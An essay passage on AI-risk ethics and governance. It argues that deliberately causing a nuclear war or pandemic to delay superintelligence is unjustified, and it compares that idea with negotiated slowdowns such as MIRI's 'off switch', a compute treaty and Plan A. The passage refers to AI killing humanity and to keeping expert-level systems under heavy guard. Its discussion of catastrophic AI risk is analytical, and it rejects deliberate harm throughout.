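Counting only people now alive doesn't remove the difficulty. Bostrom assumes people have 40 years left to live on average, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400. Launching one immediately then increases life expectancy as long as the risk that it kills everyone is below about 97%. In a footnote, he says the risk could also stand for the share of humanity expected to die. One critic pointed out that the same calculation would favor a deal in which 97% of people certainly die and the other 3% live for 1,400 years, because 3% of 1,400 is 42, which is more than 40. Bostrom offers his model as one way of looking at the problem and endorses no policy, but the example shows how little an average tells us about who is harmed for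 others' benefit.

A consequentialist can accept the verdict in the imaginary case but deny that any real person could ever be so sure. That is consistent, though many people will feel that the theory gives the right answer for the wrong reason. Killing billions of people seems wrong because of what it does to them, and the difficulty of forecasting seems at best a secondary objection.

### Rights and rules

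According to rights-based theories, people have a right not to be killed, even if killing them would lead to a better overall result. The standard example is a surgeon who could save five patients by killing one healthy visitor and transplanting the organs. Most people think the surgeon must not do it. Deliberately causing a nuclear war or pandemic to improve humanity's chances of surviving AGI would be even harder to justify, because it might not improve those chances and most of the people it was meant to save have not been born.

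Even if AI would soon have killed the victims of a nuclear war or pandemic anyway, that wouldn't do much to justify causing their deaths, just as a surgeon may not take the organs of a visitor who will probably die next year. The premise would also be true only if extinction were nearly certain.

Some rights theorists hold that people may cause certain harms as a side effect but not as a means. A general may bomb a weapons factory, for instance, knowing that some civilians nearby will die. This wouldn't excuse a deliberate pandemic, because the deaths themselves would be the means of delaying AGI. Other theorists hold that rights give way when the alternative is bad enough, and human extinction is the most obvious example. But they usually require that the harm be necessary and very likely to prevent the worse outcome. Nobody can show that a shock would meet either condition, particularly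 while a peaceful slowdown remains possible.

In rule-based theories, whether an act is justified depends on what would happen if everyone followed the same principle. A rule that allowed people to cause a catastrophe whenever they were convinced it would help humanity would appeal mostly to fanatics and people who were mistaken. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, for example, had forecast an apocalyptic war when it released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

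Such a rule would do harm even if nobody acted on it. Governments would have good reason to treat everyone worried about AI as a possible threat, and alignment researchers would lose the trust they need to advise ministers or inspect companies. A firm ban on mass killing would avoid these harms with very little loss, because nobody could reliably recognise the rare case in which breaking it would help.

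The same objections apply to deliberately risking a catastrophe. Raising the chance of a nuclear war that would kill 5 billion people by one percentage point adds 50 million expected deaths, about as many as the 1918 influenza caused. Governments do sometimes accept a small risk of war for another purpose, such as defending an ally or enforcing a treaty, but they have strong reason to keep that risk as low as they can. Someone who believed that a war would improve humanity's odds of surviving AGI would judge such a risk badly, because they would see some benefit in the outcome everyone else was trying to avoid.

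### Preventing nuclear war and pandemics

The possibility that a shock would help doesn't remove the usual case for preventing one, which doesn't depend on AI or on the distant future. Shulman and Thornley make that case with the kind of cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already use for road safety and pollution.

They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. They calculate a 17% chance of such a catastrophe over a century, using Ord's estimates of 5% for full-scale nuclear war, 3% for engineered pandemics and 10% for AI. This gives an average American about a 1% chance of dying in a global catastrophe in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

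They then estimate that a package of measures would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume that it would reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The package includes prototype vaccines, safer laboratories, monitoring of waste water for new diseases and AI safety research. The United States would also take its intercontinental missiles off hair-trigger alert and strengthen international nuclear inspections.

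A catastrophe that killed 5 billion of at most 9 billion people would kill at least five in nine Americans, so the package saves about 181,500 American lives on average. American agencies value small reductions in the risk of death at $7 million or more per life saved. That makes the benefit $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at a steep 7% a year over ten years. The package therefore pays for itself even without counting benefits to other countries, and about 80% of the years of life it saves go to Americans who are already alive.

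An extreme pessimist could object that these people may not live to enjoy the benefit. If there is a 90% chance that AI kills everyone within the decade, the benefit falls from $646 billion to about $65 billion, far less than the cost. But Shulman and Thornley chose cautious figures. On assumptions they consider more reasonable, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost, and a tenth of that is still about twice the cost.

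Most disasters that prevention would stop are also too small to delay AI by decades. According to Shulman and Thornley, COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. That alone would cover the cost of the pandemic measures they list. People who believe a catastrophe would improve humanity's odds of surviving AGI have no reason to oppose preventing a pandemic of this size, because COVID-19 did not slow AI down.

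This leaves only the very largest disasters. Suppose a shock would raise humanity's chance of survival from 10% to 19%, and prevention makes a shock 0.1 percentage points less likely. Prevention then lowers the overall chance of survival by about 1 in 11,000 and saves 5 million lives on average. A strict expected-value calculation with trillions of future people could still weigh against prevention, but only if the believer was confident that a shock would raise the chance of survival, when it could easily lower it. For anyone with more moderate views on AI, preventing these disasters both saves lives and improves humanity's chance of survival.

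If a catastrophe might happen anyway, the claim would justify trying to improve what survivors do afterwards, by storing alignment research and building refuges. Shulman and Thornley think governments should fund refuges designed to help civilisation recover, provided people now alive are willing to pay for them.

### Buying the time on purpose

The claim is that a nuclear war or severe pandemic would improve humanity's chances by delaying AI. A company or government can also delay AI deliberately, which leaves the researchers alive, the universities open and the computers running.

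Bostrom gives a formula for how long to wait. If p₀ is the risk from launching a superintelligence today, r is the rate at which research reduces that risk, and m₀ and m₁ are people's yearly chances of dying before and after a successful launch, the best waiting time is

t = (1/r) × ln( p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) )

He sets m₀ at 1 in 40 and m₁ at 1 in 1,400. Waiting does harm in his model because about 170,000 people die every day, many of whom a superintelligence might have saved. If the risk today is 90% and research removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, the formula gives a wait of 26 years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 69%.

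Bostrom doesn't consider a shock, but his model makes it easy to compare one with a peaceful delay of the same length.

| What happens | Average years of life left for people alive today |
|---|---|
| Someone launches a superintelligence now | 140 |
| Everyone waits 26 years in peace | 243 |
| A shock kills half of humanity and causes the same 26-year delay | 122 |

The last row generously assumes that alignment research continues at full speed after the shock and that nobody dies later of hunger or cold. Even so, people alive today would do worse than if a developer launched immediately at a 90% risk. The shock would be better for them than an immediate launch if it killed fewer than about 43% of them, but it could never be better than the peaceful delay.

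These results depend on Bostrom's inputs, and his paper has angry critics. Haggstrom reads it as mostly an argument for rushing ahead, which he calls "abhorrent" under present circumstances. Bostrom and Haggstrom disagree about how long to wait, but neither recommends a disaster as a way to cause the delay.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants a much longer delay than Bostrom does. Its research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), proposes that countries first build an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical tools they would need to stop dangerous AI work everywhere. They could then use it to halt that work until researchers had good reason to be confident they could continue safely, which might take decades. MIRI compares this plan with light regulation, a race led by the American government, and a stand-off in which countries threaten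 to sabotage one another's projects. MIRI already favoured a halt, and in its judgement a halt is the only one of the four options where the risks of war and of losing control of AI are both low.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for such a halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would cap the computing power used in training, track AI chips, check how their owners used them and ban research that brought superintelligence closer. People could keep using existing AI systems under the treaty, whereas a nuclear war could easily deprive them of those systems, along with hospitals and food.

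The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is less restrictive. The group, a non-profit best known for its *AI 2027* scenario, describes Plan A, in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan, explains it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips and track down the existing ones, of which the group thinks they could find about 98.5%. They move the chips to data centres that both sides can inspect. Companies keep building better AI, but only up to a limit that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at systems about as capable as the best human experts, keep those systems under heavy guard, and put them to work on alignment.

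This is a slowdown only compared with what the group otherwise expects. In their introduction to an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's lead authors, Rodriguez and Cox say the economy in the scenario still roughly doubles every year. The extra years from a shock, by contrast, would come with decades of poverty.

Ten years may be too short if alignment needs the long chain of insights that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. But people have also proposed longer deliberate delays. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant preferred a shutdown of more than 25 years and thought that strict chip limits alone might provide a delay of 15 to 30 years. One of the plan's authors replied that a longer shutdown was a serious option and might be better than Plan A. So a deliberate slowdown could in principle last as long as the setback from a large war.

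A planned pause could also be timed better than a delay caused by a catastrophe, which nobody could end at will. The pause could begin, as Bostrom suggests, once researchers had an AGI-level system to test, and end when the tests went well.

### If a slowdown proves impossible

The obvious objection is that governments will never agree to any of this. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist. Axios' *First look* (2026) notes that Plan A faces a gridlocked Congress and tension between the United States and China. Commenting on the plan's announcement, one reader argued that a government that really believed in superintelligence would be more likely to seize the AI companies than to leave them in private hands and negotiate with China.

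Enforcement would also be difficult. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how a slowdown could give rival countries time to solve technical problems and prepare society, but only if each could check that the other was complying. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) covers research, which is harder to check than chips because inspectors would have to find out what people were working on, not just track physical objects.

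Slowdowns may not last, either. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives two discouraging examples from arms control. Russia and the United States limited their nuclear arsenals for decades, but the last of those treaties, New START, lapsed in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. A country that had hidden 1.5% of its chips might build something dangerous after a decade or so, and cheaper hardware would eventually let small groups do the same. Alexander concludes that people should plan to finish whatever they need the slowdown for within a decade or two.

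Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. A pause might start too early and discredit later ones, push AI work into secret military projects, or require so much surveillance that it led towards dictatorship. It might also cause a recession in which people fought over what was left, or let hardware accumulate so that progress jumped when it resumed. He prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead to take extra care, because that ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But current leads are only a few months. Several risks on his list, including the recession, the military secrecy and the longer exposure to other dangers, apply at least as well to the world after a nuclear war as to a pause.

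Political will can change, though. By July 2026, according to Axios, the Trump administration had just come around to the idea of AI safety. Plan A depends on a much larger change of the same kind. In its scenario, alarming advances in AI convince the American government that events are getting out of control, and the government offers China a deal.

Alexander says the AI Futures Project published the plan so that governments would have one ready if such a crisis came. Haggstrom calls the view that a halt is literally impossible "fatalistic and self-fulfilling".

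The difficulty of a slowdown makes the odds claim somewhat more plausible, because it lowers humanity's chances without a shock. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a good slowdown, which would raise the chance of surviving AGI from 10% to 60%. Humanity's overall chance of survival without a shock is then 20%. With the earlier dangers of 2% and 5%, a society that rebuilt after a shock would need at least a 21.5% chance of surviving AGI to break even. If a slowdown is impossible, it would need only 10.7%. Someone who gives up on slowdowns therefore has a reason to find the odds claim more plausible, but a war would destroy any remaining chance of a slowdown.

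This does not support the policy claim. A surgeon who can't find a donor still may not take a visitor's organs. The survivors of a shock would also have to solve the same coordination problem before they built AGI, unless the delay had given them a complete solution to alignment. Rivals would have to trust one another's inspectors after a disaster that may have left them less willing to.

A failed slowdown would also do far less harm than a failed shock. If the United States and China slowed AI development for eight years and then stopped cooperating, the race would resume and most of the danger would return. But researchers would have had eight more years to work on alignment, without a war or pandemic killing their colleagues or shutting down their computers.
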